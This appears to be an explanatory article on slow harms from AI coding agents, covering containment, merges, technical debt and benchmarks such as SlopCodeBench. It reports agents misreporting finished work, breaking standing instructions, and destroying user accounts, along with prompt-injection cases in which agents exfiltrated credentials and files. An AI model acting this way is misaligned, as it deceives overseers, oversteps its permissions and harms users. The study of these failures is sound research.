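# Slow harms from AI coding agents that containment does not stop

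## What are slow harms, and why does containment not stop them?

A coding agent is an AI system that carries out programming tasks over many steps with little supervision. A person describes a task in ordinary language, such as "let customers cancel an order". The agent reads the code, finds which files to change, edits them, runs the program to test whether it works, and returns the result. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot cloud agent are coding agents. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* lists planning, fixing bugs, adding features and updating documentation among the jobs the agent can do in the background.

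Much of the security work on AI coding agents deals with sudden damage, such as deleted files, stolen passwords or an attacker taking control of the agent. The usual defense is containment, which means enforced limits on the files, networks, credentials and systems an agent can reach. Slow harm is damage that builds up over many accepted changes, none of which looks serious alone. Each change does what the user asked for, but after some months the project is hard to change or has security holes that nobody put there on purpose. Containment does little against this because the damage is in work that the user requested and accepted.

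### How a change gets into a project

Programmers keep a project's files in a repository, which also stores past versions. They save their work as commits, which are sets of edits, each with a note on what changed. To avoid disturbing the shared version, they make these commits on a branch, a separate line of development. When the work is ready, they open a pull request, which is a proposal to bring the branch's changes into the shared version. On GitHub, the most widely used site for this, each pull request has a page that shows the edits line by line, the discussion about them and the results of automated checks, according to GitHub's *About pull requests*.

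Most of those checks are tests, small programs that run part of the software and compare the result with the expected one. A test might place an order, cancel it and check that the refund is the right amount. A regression test checks that a change has not broken behavior that used to work. Tests cover only the behavior that somebody thought to write down, so projects add review, in which another person reads the edits and approves them or asks for improvements. At Google, a second engineer must confirm that the code is appropriate and does what its author claims, and an owner of that part of the code must also approve it.

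Merging a proposed change means accepting it into the shared version of the project. The project's owners eventually deploy that version, installing it on the machines that serve real users. Before the merge, tests and reviewers mostly check one change at a time.

### What containment limits

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, describes in detail how the company contains its agents. Its engineers divide the risk of an agent into the likelihood of a failure and the damage a failure could do, which they call the "blast radius". Better training and safeguards have lowered the likelihood, but the possible damage keeps growing as agents become more capable and receive more access. Containment is meant to cap that damage. The engineers do not want to rely only on a person approving each step, since people who see many requests stop reading them closely.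 They also do not rely on training alone, because it shapes what a model tends to do but does not limit what it can do. A hard limit on access works the same way whether the trouble starts with a careless user, a model that finds an unexpected route to its goal, or an attacker.

One form of containment is a sandbox, a set of restrictions that the operating system enforces on a running program. Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent read files and write inside the project's folder, and it blocks the network unless the user allows it. Another form is a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system and files. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop product for office work, runs code in a virtual machine that can see only the folders the user has chosen to share, while passwords stay on the real computer. A third form, egress controls, limits which addresses the agent can send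 data to.

An internal exercise showed why Anthropic wants limits on file access and outgoing traffic. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a routine-looking set of instructions that included copying the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude copied them in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the request came from a legitimate user, a filter looking for suspicious behavior had nothing to find. Anthropic concluded that only those limits would have prevented this.

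Other vendors have built similar barriers. GitHub bars Copilot from merging pull requests or writing directly to a project's main branch, and recommends giving each agent session a fresh virtual machine. It also puts a firewall around the agent, which it says helps manage the risk of leaking code or other sensitive information.

### The merge as a permitted path

All of these limits control which folders, addresses and passwords an agent can use. A coding agent is useless without access to at least one of them. Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent write in the project's folder because that is its job, and Anthropic concedes that in Cowork, a compromised Claude could still damage whatever is in the shared folder. The finished work, such as a bug fix, also has to leave the container to be useful.

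One incident Anthropic describes shows how harm can pass through an approved channel while the boundary works as designed. Cowork's list of approved destinations included Anthropic's own servers because the product cannot run without them. An outside party reported that a malicious file in the user's folder could carry hidden instructions and an attacker's access key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to the attacker's account on those servers. The traffic control let the files through because the destination was on the list. Anthropic concluded that approving a destination means approving everything that anyone can do there. Its engineers fixed the vulnerability with a relay program that rejects any request without the session's own token.

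A merge is the same kind of permitted path, but it allows far more, because a merged change can do anything the program can do. The repair doesn't work for merges, because it depends on a relay program instantly comparing a token with the correct one, and no token identifies a change that will make the next fifty changes harder.

A person also authorizes the change to cross the boundary. When a developer merges a pull request, the change enters the project under the project's own rules, so there is no violation to detect. GitHub deliberately leaves this decision to people by barring Copilot from merging. Tired reviewers may approve changes too readily, but even a careful reviewer who reads one change well can miss damage that arises only from many changes combined.

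Finally, the effect comes later and in a different place. The agent may have no network access or passwords while it works, but the merged code runs on the company's servers with whatever access the company has given its software, perhaps to the customer database and the payment provider. Anthropic's engineers point out that credentials that never enter the sandbox cannot leak from it. However, the agent's code gets access to those credentials once the company deploys it. In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) note that a successful merge does not show whether a contribution will remain stable.

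Extending containment to the contents of the code, so that none leaves the sandbox until a filter approves it, would make containment depend on judgments about quality, which can be wrong. Containment was attractive because it did not depend on anyone's judgment. Projects already use such filters, including tests, automatic scanners and reviewers, and they are worth having.

### Two hundred changes to a small web service

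In an invented but ordinary case, one developer uses a coding agent to help run a web service that sports clubs use to book rooms in a town's community centers. Over several months, the developer merges 200 of the agent's changes. Every change passes its tests, and the developer reads most of the changes.

The first version contains one function (a named piece of code that other code can call) that decides whether a person may see or alter a booking. The 40th change adds invoices, and the agent writes a new check in the invoice files that compares the person's account number with that of the club's treasurer. The 120th change adds a phone app, whose check reads the person's role from a login token that stays valid for 30 days. Each check gives correct answers when it is merged. Then the town decides that suspended members must lose access at once. Change 171 adds this rule to the original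 function, with a passing test that a suspended member cannot open a booking. The other two checks lack the rule, so a suspended treasurer can still download the club's invoices, and a suspended member with the phone app can keep booking rooms for up to 30 days, until the token expires.

Something similar has happened with prices. Clubs with youth teams pay half, and the agent wrote that rule separately into the booking page, the monthly invoice, the phone app and the refund code because four different tasks needed it. Changing the discount now takes four edits, and anyone who misses one will charge some clubs one price and refund them another.

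The function that creates a booking began with 30 lines. Forty requests later, it has 600 and handles recurring bookings, waiting lists and a special case for the swimming pool. Its branches depend on one another in undocumented ways. The developer has tried twice to tidy it and broken something each time. Now both the developer and the agent add new cases at the end rather than risk changing the existing code.

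Nobody attacked this service, and the agent never left its sandbox. It is less clear whether the agent departed from the developer's intent, because the developer requested every change but did not ask for what resulted.

The three kinds of damage differ in whom they harm and how they can be repaired. The copied discount rule is technical debt, which is future work created by a change that meets an immediate need. The developer has to do that work only when the discount changes, so if it never changes, the copies do almost no harm. The rival permission checks are an inconsistent security pattern. They harm the clubs whose invoices leak, and any suspended member can exploit them from change 171 onward, even if the developer never touches the code again. The booking function shows degraded design, meaning that the program's parts no longer divide the work in a way that a person can follow.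 A developer can replace four copies of a discount rule with one in an afternoon, but no single edit would repair the booking function, because each of its forty additions was reasonable given the ones before it. Many programmers would call all of this technical debt, and the categories do overlap, but a count of duplicated lines would detect the copied discount rule and not the security flaw that gives the suspended treasurer access.

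Single changes give little warning because a harm too small to notice in one merge can become large over many. If each merge makes later changes 1% more laborious, no reviewer could notice the difference. But after 200 merges, the next change would take three times as much work as the first if the increases add up, and about 7.3 times as much if they compound (1.01^200). Real projects would have to be measured to find out whether they follow either curve.

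### Decay before AI

Software decayed in this way long before AI agents existed. Ward Cunningham described the problem as debt in *The WyCash Portfolio Management System* (1992), a short report on a program for managing short-term securities. His team had rewritten the mature parts of the program many times, and he warned against leaving immature code in place. Such code "may work fine and be completely acceptable to the customer", he wrote, but too much of it makes a program "unmasterable". He compared shipping it to borrowing. A little debt speeds the work if the team repays it promptly with a rewrite, and the interest is the time programmers lose to not-quite-right code. His satisfied customer is in much the same position as the developer who merges change 40. Martin Fowler cautions in *Technical Debt* that this debt behaves unlike most financial loans, because a team that accepts poor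 design for speed is slowed down by it within weeks.

Meir Lehman, who studied programming at IBM in 1969, had reached a related idea from data. He derived what he called laws of software evolution, first published in 1974, from the history of IBM's OS/360 operating system. The first law is that a program in use has to keep changing or become less useful. The second, in its 1978 wording, is that a large program's complexity increases as people change the program, "unless work is done to maintain or reduce it".

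Lehman's second law, that complexity rises unless people work to reduce it, has not held up everywhere. *The Evolution of the Laws of Software Evolution* (Herraiz, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2013) reviewed four decades of research and found good support for the laws of continuing change and continuing growth. But many studies of open-source projects contradicted the law of rising complexity, finding that later changes did not become more difficult. Decay is therefore common but not inevitable, and whether it happens may depend largely on the work done to prevent it. The review describes a 1980 model based on the balance between progressive work, which adds features, and antiregressive work, which keeps a program well structured and documented. An agent that receives only feature requests is asked to do only progressive work.

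Code written by human teams can also get worse without any bad actor. *The purpose of code review*, a guide for contributors to the tidyverse family of packages for the statistics language R, warns reviewers that codebases often degrade through small losses, and that this is not necessarily anyone's fault.

Agents add speed and a tendency to copy existing code. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team at OpenAI that built an internal product with no hand-written code. In five months the repository grew to about a million lines through roughly 1,500 merged pull requests, an average of 3.5 per engineer per day. At that rate, three engineers would merge the booking service's 200 changes in 19 working days. Codex reproduced patterns it found in the repository, including uneven and poor ones, so the code drifted. For a time the team spent every Friday cleaning up. It has since handed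 much of that work to agents and is satisfied so far, though Lopopolo writes that nobody there yet knows how the design of such a system will hold together over years. This is one team's account, with no comparison group, but OpenAI sells Codex and so has little reason to exaggerate the problems.

### Where the argument needs qualifying

Engineers can limit the harm a bad change does after it is merged. In a staged release, they give a new version to a small share of users and watch for errors before releasing it to everyone else. They can also restrict the deployed software's privileges, which can make the worst outcome less severe. Anthropic observes that companies can use an agent far more widely if it can only read a database than if it can write to the live system, and the same reasoning applies to the code an agent writes. If the town had kept its invoices in a separate database that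 the phone app couldn't reach, the app's faulty check could have exposed bookings but not invoices.

Neither measure slows the accumulation. A staged release compares a new version with the previous one, and version 171 of the booking service hardly differs from version 170, which already carries nearly all of the damage. Narrow privileges limit the harm from a security hole, but they do nothing about the copied discount or the 600-line function, which waste working time rather than put data at risk. A project can also undo, or revert, a merge, as GitHub's *Incorporating changes from a pull request* explains. That works for one bad change that somebody catches early, but by the time the booking function causes trouble, dozens of later changes depend on it.

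The human authorization is a weaker point in the argument, because some projects merge automatically. GitHub has a setting that merges a pull request once it meets all of the project's requirements. If those include human approval, a person still decides about each change, but if they consist only of tests, the person has decided once, by choosing the rule. Lopopolo reports that people on the OpenAI team could review pull requests but did not have to, and that the agents often merged their own. Containment still does not stop slow harms in such projects, and automatic merging removes the one moment when somebody might have asked why the service needed a third permission check.

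It is hard to tell from public records how often people review agents' changes. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 agent pull requests in popular GitHub repositories and found no recorded review on 61% of them, though a maintainer can read a change without leaving a trace. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, by Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), counted only merged pull requests and followed them over time. The share of agent changes that received no human review fell from over half in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, close to the rate for human work. But for 40% of the agent pull requests in the same data, the only human reviewer was the developer who had set the agent to work. Agarwal and colleagues found that agent changes get more independent review than human ones if that developer counts as independent, and less if not.

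*Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) reports that the account that submitted the pull request also merged it in 77.5% of merged agent pull requests, compared with 57.6% of human ones. If that account belongs to the developer, the person who approves the code's move out of containment is the same person who requested the work. If it belongs to the agent, the merge may involve no person.

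## When does a slow harm count as misalignment with the user's intent?

Calling the state of the booking service misaligned requires showing that it differs from what the developer wanted. That is harder to show for a tangled function than for a deleted database.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, told the podcast AXRP (2021) that an AI system is aligned if it is trying to do what its users want, and misaligned if it is not. An agent that tries to help but makes a mess through clumsiness is still aligned by this definition. Researchers who study logged coding sessions can't see what the agent was trying to do, so they tend to call its work misaligned whenever it departs from what the user wanted, whatever the cause. That includes departures from requirements nobody stated, such as keeping the code easy to change. Judging a slow harm therefore involves asking both whether the work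 departed from the user's intent and whether the agent lacked the skill to do better or had the wrong priorities.

### Three ways to depart from intent

An agent can break an explicit instruction. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer who wanted a minimal database change to let one column hold empty values. The agent expanded it into a full migration workflow.

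An agent can also misread what a user wants but hasn't said. In another case from the same study, a developer asked whether a page of trending memes could have pagination. The agent built infinite scroll, which loads more items as the reader moves down, and called it pagination. In their next message, the developer asked how to get to the next page.

An agent can also fulfill a clear request exactly and still damage an interest that the user would have named if asked. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) gives the example of a user whose checkout keeps timing out and who asks for a module that retries the payment. But the project's logs show that a timed-out payment has usually gone through and only the reply was lost, so retrying it would usually charge the customer twice.

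Slow harm mostly consists of such neglected interests, though the classification can depend on which change you look at. When the agent wrote separate permission checks in changes 40 and 120 of the booking service, it did what the developer asked but neglected the developer's interest in keeping the rule in one place. At change 171, the developer asked for suspended members to lose access, and the agent blocked them in only one of three places, so it either misread what the developer wanted or carried out the instruction badly.

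The 600-line booking function is harder to classify. If the agent had offered, at each of the forty requests, to spend another hour restructuring it, the developer might sensibly have declined every time. But the developer would never have chosen to end up with a function that everyone is afraid to edit. Diffuse misalignment is a departure from the user's intent that is small in each of many outputs and shows mainly in their combined effect.

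Almost every developer wants clean code if it takes no extra time or effort, so a fair question about what the user would have said has to include the trade-off. Cunningham's comparison with debt allows for deliberate borrowing, and a team that needs a demonstration by Friday may be happy with four copies of the discount rule. The same code can match the user's intent in one project and violate it in another, so there is a limit to what anyone can conclude from the code alone.

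Liu and colleagues examined 100 real sessions and found that 56% of the opening instructions omitted requirements that later proved necessary. The agent could have inferred 52% of the useful later requirements from the project itself. In *SWE-chat*, a collection of logged sessions from open-source developers, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026).

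### Lack of skill or wrong priorities

Suppose the agent writes a fourth copy of the discount rule. It may have failed to find the other three, or it may have found them and added another because that was the quickest way to pass a test. The merged code is identical either way, but the remedies differ. A more capable model should be better at finding the copies, but greater capability alone does not change what training has rewarded.

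*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), on an early OpenAI model also called Codex, offers a test for misalignment with the user's intent. A model is misaligned if it produces one output when the user would prefer another, even though it can produce the preferred output and can tell which one the user wants. The researchers showed the model three solved problems, with either correct or subtly buggy solutions, and gave it a new one. Over 158 problems, it wrote worse code after the buggy examples, and the gap grew with model size. An explicit instruction to write correct code helped only a little. The researchers concluded that the model could do better and was continuing the pattern in the examples. They conceded that the strange input might have confused it, which would be a lack of skill, but thought this unlikely because such bugs are common in its training data.

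That model is obsolete, but the two conditions are still useful. The simplest way to check the first is to tell the agent what was missing and see whether it can then do the job. Liu and colleagues did this with eight frontier models and found that they usually could. Each of the 64 tasks had five requirements that an agent could discover from the code, the records or trial runs. When the instruction spelled out all five, the models met every requirement at the first attempt in 61% to 83% of tasks. When it spelled out at most two, success rates fell by 53 to 67 percentage points, to between 3% and 28%.

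Finding out what to build is also a skill, however, and the evidence is mixed on whether agents fail because they lack it. The researchers audited 100 failed attempts. In 21 of them, the agent's own trial run printed the violation, but the agent made no edit to fix it through four submissions. In 25, the agent replaced a rule documented in the project with one of its own and defended the replacement. These agents had the evidence in front of them, though they may not have understood what it implied. Agents told to treat the request as evidence and investigate the project also met 16 to 34 percentage points more of the requirements on the first attempt than agents told to take the request literally. At least part of the shortfall therefore depends on what an agent sets out to do.

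The same difficulty arises outside programming. A model that omits something helpful produces the same text as a model that cannot supply it. *DistressBench* (2026) tested how models reply to people in crisis and gave them the grading criterion afterwards. For 85% of the marks they had lost, the models could pick out the reply that met the criterion but did not treat it as the better message. They were unable to tell the replies apart for only 4% of the lost marks. This fits wrong priorities better than lack of skill, although models given their own account of what was missing fixed it only 53% of the time.

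An agent's answers about its own work can also help show whether a harm counts as misalignment. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research describes months of trouble with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which often skipped the harder parts of large tasks and then reported that they had finished. When asked whether they had completed the full instructions, the models typically answered at once that they hadn't. That suggests the information was available to them when they claimed success. A model flagging a fault in code it has just written is similar evidence. The researcher suspects that training rewarded apparent success on hard-to-check tasks and sees no intentional sabotage, but says it is often unclear how much an example reflects alignment or capability. These observations come from one person doing unusually difficult work with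 models that Anthropic has since replaced. The researcher estimated a 70% chance, roughly, that the behavior would be greatly reduced within a year.

The most capable agents do not always stay closest to the task. *No More, No Less* (2026) tested agents working at a command line by planting both useful cues and distracting instructions in the material they read. Many agents acted on both. GPT-5.5 had the highest capability but comparatively low alignment with the task, while Claude Opus 4.7's alignment came much closer to its capability.

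Repeating a task shows whether an agent errs in the same direction each time. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) splits models' errors into bias, which is consistent, and variance, which is random. The longer the models spent reasoning and acting, the larger the share of error that came from variance. Random error suggests that a model is not consistently pursuing a wrong goal, which is reassuring if the worry is hidden aims. It is less reassuring for a codebase, because random errors in a program do not cancel out. If an agent writes a permission check three different ways on three occasions, its variance is high, and the inconsistency itself harms the codebase.

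### When instructions conflict with trained values

*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) tested priorities more directly. It gave coding agents a standing instruction that favored one value over another and counted how often they broke it over twelve consecutive programming requests. The three pairs of values were usefulness of data against privacy, convenience against security, and speed against security. In the convenience version, the instruction required the agent to write test passwords directly into the code, which security guides forbid.

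For each pair, the researchers ran four versions of the experiment. The instruction favored one value or the other, and the code either had comments arguing for the opposite value or did not. The comments ranged from a colleague's friendly tip about slow login checks to a notice that auditors had found a critical privacy breach. Three models (GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1) each did ten runs per version, for 360 runs in total. The instructions allowed only a yes-or-no choice at each step, so a simple text search could find the violations.

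GPT-5 mini drifted the most. When it was told to skip a repeated login check for speed and comments argued for security, it was breaking the instruction in every run by the ninth request. When it was told to export raw user records, it hardly ever disobeyed until comments argued for privacy, and then it nearly always did. Haiku 4.5 also drifted toward privacy under pressure from comments but rarely broke instructions otherwise. Neither model drifted much away from security or privacy. Grok Code Fast 1 did, exporting personal data against its instructions after comments complained of lost accuracy.

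The researchers also had another model, Gemini 3 Flash, judge whether each violation was deliberate or a failure of capability. The judge agreed with the text search about GPT-5 mini's drift toward security, because the agent had openly planned the violations. In the convenience experiment without hostile comments, GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1 also left out more and more of the required passwords, but the judge saw no clear intent. Saebo and colleagues suspect the models were simply failing to follow the constraint. Violations can thus increase for different reasons, and only the accompanying explanations distinguish them.

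This experiment is in tension with the payment example. Liu and colleagues want an agent to use the project's records to correct a request, while Saebo and colleagues count it as a violation when an agent follows comments in the project over an instruction. The cases differ because the payment request did not cover double charges, whereas the standing instructions already specified how to resolve the conflict. The export instruction also cited an agreement that authorized the use of raw data. An agent that finds an audit notice contradicting such an instruction has good reason to stop and ask, but not to decide for itself.

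The codebases were small, the choices somewhat contrived, and all three pairs involved privacy or security. The results therefore don't show whether agents would also drift between readable code and fast code, for example, which matters more for technical debt. The pattern over time is still relevant to slow harm, because an agent that passes a compliance check on its first request may be breaking the same rule by its ninth. Deliberate sabotage could also be spread across many small changes that each look like ordinary carelessness.

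### Low stakes and continued retraining

If each change matters so little, one optimistic response is to let the agent make mistakes, collect them and train it to do better. Christiano argues that this should work in a low-stakes setting, which he defines as one where no small number of the AI's decisions matters much, so people care only about its average behavior over a long time. He proposed solving this simplified part of the alignment problem before the harder part, in which a single decision can be catastrophic.

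One of the main worries about AI systems is that they will behave badly in situations unlike those in their training. In a low-stakes setting this does little harm, because developers train the system on the new situations and it adapts before the losses add up to much. The developers therefore don't have to foresee the difficult cases.

Christiano gives this a mathematical form. Let T be the number of decisions, ρ the most that a single decision can change the outcome, and k the delay, counted in decisions, before the system can learn from what happened. The aim is to keep the total loss, compared with a perfectly aligned system, to the order of ρk√T. The bound on the average loss per decision then shrinks as T grows. Going from 100 decisions to 10,000, for example, raises the bound on the total loss only tenfold, so the bound on the average falls to a tenth. Mathematicians can prove such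 bounds for convex training problems, a well-behaved class that excludes neural networks, but Christiano expects something similar to hold for neural networks too.

The argument works only if somebody scores each decision at its true value, including its later effects. The true score of change 40 in the booking service would reflect the fact that a suspended treasurer can still download invoices after change 171. But a reviewer at change 40 sees a correct check and a passing test and scores the change highly, and training on that score teaches the model to write more checks like it. More retraining makes the agent better at earning approval, so it removes a harm only if the people giving approval can recognize that harm. Christiano concedes that nobody can compute the true values, partly because some consequences take years to appear. He regards finding a good enough objective as the main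 remaining difficulty in the low-stakes case.

The flaw from change 40 becomes visible 131 merges later at the earliest. This delay makes things worse because it acts like a large k in Christiano's formula. The developer of a booking service cannot retrain the model anyway. The company that trains it can, but would need to know what a customer's code looked like months after the session ended.

Christiano thinks a situation can be unsafe even when the stakes are low. He imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny steps over thousands of days. If people cannot understand what the AI is doing, he argues, things can still gradually go badly wrong. He had infrastructure and government in mind, but a software project with sandboxes, tests and pull requests is a small version of such a world.

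### What developers object to

Retraining depends on the corrections people give, and Tang and colleagues have the largest record of those for coding agents. It covers 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories, dating from September 2024 to April 2026. Of these, 14,789 come from public logs saved with SpecStory, a tool that exports chat histories, and 5,785 come from an early version of Baumann and colleagues' public collection.

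Tang and colleagues defined misalignment as a breakdown that became visible because the developer corrected the agent or objected. GPT-5.4 read each session and extracted candidate episodes, with quotations as evidence. In a second pass, it discarded episodes that the quotations did not support, leaving 16,118 of 29,896. Two experts checked a random 200 of these and judged 93% genuine (confidence interval 89% to 96%). GPT-5.4 then labeled each episode's form, cause, cost and resolution. An episode could have more than one form, so the shares below total more than 100%.

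| Form of misalignment | All episodes | In a code editor | On the command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent broke an explicit constraint | 38.33% | 32.26% | 49.49% |
| Agent misread the developer's intent | 26.95% | 28.39% | 24.31% |
| Agent misreported its own work | 22.58% | 20.36% | 26.66% |
| Agent wrote faulty code | 17.82% | 22.89% | 8.49% |
| Agent misdiagnosed the project | 11.56% | 12.78% | 9.30% |
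| Agent went beyond the request | 10.20% | 11.50% | 7.80% |
| Agent ran malformed commands | 2.87% | 2.09% | 4.32% |

Broken instructions and misread wishes are at the top of the table. Neglected interests have no separate row and appear only where a developer noticed the damage and complained. Agents' inaccurate reports on their own work matter for slow harm because developers use these reports to decide what to check. In one session, the agent confirmed that all ten parts of a task were complete and working, but the developer's next message reported a database error from a missing column.

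It is hard to tell from the logs whether an agent lacked the skill to do what the user wanted or had different priorities. The most common cause, at 36.49% of cases, was failure to follow an instruction the agent had clearly received, but this label is for cases that fit no more specific explanation. The judge could not determine a cause for another 26.85%.

In 90.50% of episodes, the only visible harm was the developer's lost effort and trust, and another 8.44% did damage that was easy to reverse. Only 11 episodes, or 0.07%, did damage that was hard to reverse, including one in which the agent changed a cloud configuration and destroyed existing user accounts. The 90.50% figure is approximate, because GPT-5.4's severity labels matched the experts' in only 64% of a test sample, its worst result on any label. The finding that severe damage is rare is more reliable, because labels from a second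 model, Claude Opus 4.8, also put it below 2%. But both models labeled severity from the conversation, so the labels don't include harm that appeared only after it ended, such as months later.

Only 9.33% of episodes reached a visible resolution, and in 91.49% of those the agent fixed the problem after the developer pushed back. Agents corrected themselves without prompting in 3%. Tang and colleagues infer that the mild outcomes depend on developers continuing to watch the agents, and doubt that this will last as agents do longer jobs in the background.

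Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per user message fell. Faulty code, wrong diagnoses and overreach made up a shrinking share of episodes, while broken constraints and inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share. Because the total fell, neither of the growing categories necessarily became more frequent. The share of broken constraints rose in both editor and command-line sessions when each was analyzed separately. The share of inaccurate self-reports also rose in both, but neither rise was statistically significant, so part of the overall increase may come from the shift toward the command line, where misreporting is more common. Tang and colleagues suggest that training rewards working code more readily than honest reporting or obedience to a developer's constraints, because tests can measure whether code works.

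The study deliberately leaves out misalignment that nobody visibly corrected. If a developer quietly rewrites a bad function, or never notices that it is bad, the study doesn't count an episode. The instructions to GPT-5.4 also excluded failures in work that an agent started on its own initiative. Of the 13,778 candidates that the second pass rejected, about 39% failed because the developer had shown no dissatisfaction with what the agent did. The rule is sensible for a study of visible breakdowns, since many of those developers were probably content, but the first 170 changes to the booking service would look the same in the logs. The 16,118 episodes therefore don't measure how common unnoticed slow harm is, and finding it requires measuring the code over time.

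### Code that developers discard

Developers also react without saying anything, by deleting what the agent wrote. Baumann and colleagues traced agent-written lines through each session to the commit that followed. In their first release, in April 2026, 44% of agent-written code survived into commits. By September the collection had more than tripled, and the survival rate was 59.4%. The new sessions came from many more repositories and a wider range of agents, so the rise does not show that any particular agent improved.

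The other 41% includes code that the agent replaced itself, often after the user asked for something different, so it is not a count of bad code. People also discard good code when they change their minds or try two designs and keep one. A developer may rewrite an agent's idea in another file, which the line-by-line comparison misses, but this seems to be uncommon. In 92 of 100 deletions that Baumann and colleagues checked by hand, none of the deleted code reappeared in the commit. The logging tool stores a session only when the developer commits something from it, so sessions that developers abandoned entirely are missing. This probably makes the agents look more efficient than they were.

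Code survival is also hard to interpret. In sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed lines, 65.0% of its output survived, compared with 55.9% where human and agent shared the writing. Baumann and colleagues note that the higher rate could reflect better work or less scrutiny. Their security scans give some support to the second explanation. An automatic scanner flagged 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in commits that agents wrote almost alone, compared with 0.15 in the shared ones.

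## Does code get worse as agents keep extending their own work?

Session logs end when the developer commits, but any decay in the code would happen over many commits. To observe it, researchers need to measure successive versions of one program, all written by the same agent. Most tests of coding agents produce only one version.

### What a single task leaves out

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with automatic scoring. In a typical coding benchmark, such as SWE-bench, the agent receives a snapshot of an existing project and one problem to fix. Tests check the fix, and nobody builds on the result. Change 40 in the booking service would pass, because its permission check gave correct answers at the time. The next task would start from a fresh copy of somebody else's project, which would not contain the second check.

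Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* objects that people have already made the main design decisions in the projects that one-task benchmarks use. A fix can pass every test and still differ so much from what the maintainers would have written that they would have to build the next feature differently.

*EvoCode-Bench* (May 2026) compared how well agents extend a codebase in which a reference solution has completed all the earlier rounds (the single-round condition) with how well they extend their own code (the multi-turn condition). Most agents scored 22 to 40 percentage points higher in the single-round condition, and the best agent in that condition came third in the multi-turn one. The strongest agents mainly failed at corrections or broke things that used to work. An agent that continues from its own code also inherits its own bugs, so the lower scores don't prove that its design was bad. To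 tell bad design from bugs, researchers have to measure the structure of the code as well as its behavior.

### Thirty-six programs that keep growing

SlopCodeBench measures both. "Slop" is slang for the wordy, careless output of AI models. Gabriel Orlanski of the University of Wisconsin–Madison leads the project, with support from the company Snorkel AI and two US government agencies. The benchmark has 36 problems divided into 196 checkpoints, with three to eight checkpoints per problem. Each checkpoint introduces new requirements.

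At the first checkpoint, the agent reads a specification and writes a program from scratch. The researchers run hidden tests on the program and compute its quality metrics. They then clear the agent's session, so that only its files remain, and give it the next specification. The agent has to extend its own code without knowing what later checkpoints will require. It never sees the tests, only the explanations and examples in the specification.

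Each SlopCodeBench specification defines only the program's outward behavior, such as its commands and output format. The agent decides how to divide the work into files and functions, because the benchmark is meant to observe those design decisions.

The code-search problem shows how an early decision can matter later. At the first of five checkpoints, the agent builds a tool that searches Python files for an exact phrase or a text pattern and prints the location of each match. The second checkpoint adds JavaScript and C++ files. A single loop over each file's text can handle both checkpoints. At the third, users can also search by the structure of code. A search may contain a placeholder X that stands for any single piece of code, so "X == X" finds every place where a program compares something with itself. The tool now has to work out where each expression begins and ends, which plain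 text search does not do. Later checkpoints add automatic rewriting of matches, with a way to settle conflicts, and more programming languages.

An agent that gave each kind of search its own function at the start could add the structural search as one more function. In one run, the agent instead put nearly all the decisions into a single function. By the fifth checkpoint, that function was 117 lines long, with loops inside conditions inside other loops.

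The benchmark has three main correctness scores. A strict pass requires the program to pass the tests for the current checkpoint and all earlier ones. An isolated pass requires only the current checkpoint's tests, and a core pass requires only the most basic of those.

### How to calculate erosion and verbosity

Structural erosion is meant to detect programs like that one, where most of the complexity has collected in a few functions. The calculation starts from cyclomatic complexity (CC), the number of independent paths through a function. In simple cases, it is one plus the number of decisions. A function that halves the price for youth clubs and turns away suspended members makes two decisions, so its CC is 3. The other ingredient is source lines of code (SLOC), the number of lines that are neither blank nor comments. Each function then has a mass:

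mass = CC × √SLOC

Mass grows with the square root of a function's length, so a function four times as long with the same CC has only twice the mass. Erosion is the share of the program's total mass in functions whose CC is above 10. It ranges from 0, when no function has a CC above 10, to 1, when every function does.

Suppose a program has three functions:

| Function | CC | SLOC | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
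| Create a booking | 25 | 100 | 25 × 10 = 250 |
| Send a receipt | 5 | 16 | 5 × 4 = 20 |
| List free rooms | 6 | 25 | 6 × 5 = 30 |

Only the first function has a CC above 10, so erosion is 250 / 300, or 0.83. If the agent splits that function into four, each with 25 lines and a CC of 7, no function is above the threshold and erosion falls to 0. The four functions together still have the same 100 lines and 24 decisions, six in each.

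The split may improve the code. If one function checks the member's status, another handles the waiting list and so on, a programmer can read and test each separately. But an agent could get the same score by cutting the old function into four arbitrary pieces that pass a dozen variables to one another, which would be harder to follow than the original.

The threshold also makes the score jump. If the agent adds three decisions to one of the new functions, its CC reaches 10 and erosion stays at 0. A fourth decision raises erosion to about 0.26, even without counting the added lines. In a program with few functions, a small edit can therefore look like sudden decay.

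Verbosity is the share of a program's lines that are copies of other lines or match a needlessly wordy pattern. The tool ast-grep finds these patterns using 205 rules, one of which flags "a < b and b < c" because Python lets a programmer write "a < b < c". A line that is both copied and wordy counts once. If a 200-line program has 40 wordy lines and 30 copied ones, with 10 in both groups, its verbosity is 60 / 200, or 0.30.

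In the booking service, the erosion measure would detect the 600-line booking function, and the verbosity measure would probably detect the copied discount rule. Neither would detect the three conflicting permission checks, because each is short and written differently from the others.

### Results for fifteen models

The main experiment, in 2026, tested 15 models. The newest, GPT-5.5, had the highest strict score, 14.8% (29 of the 196 checkpoints). No model solved any problem from beginning to end.

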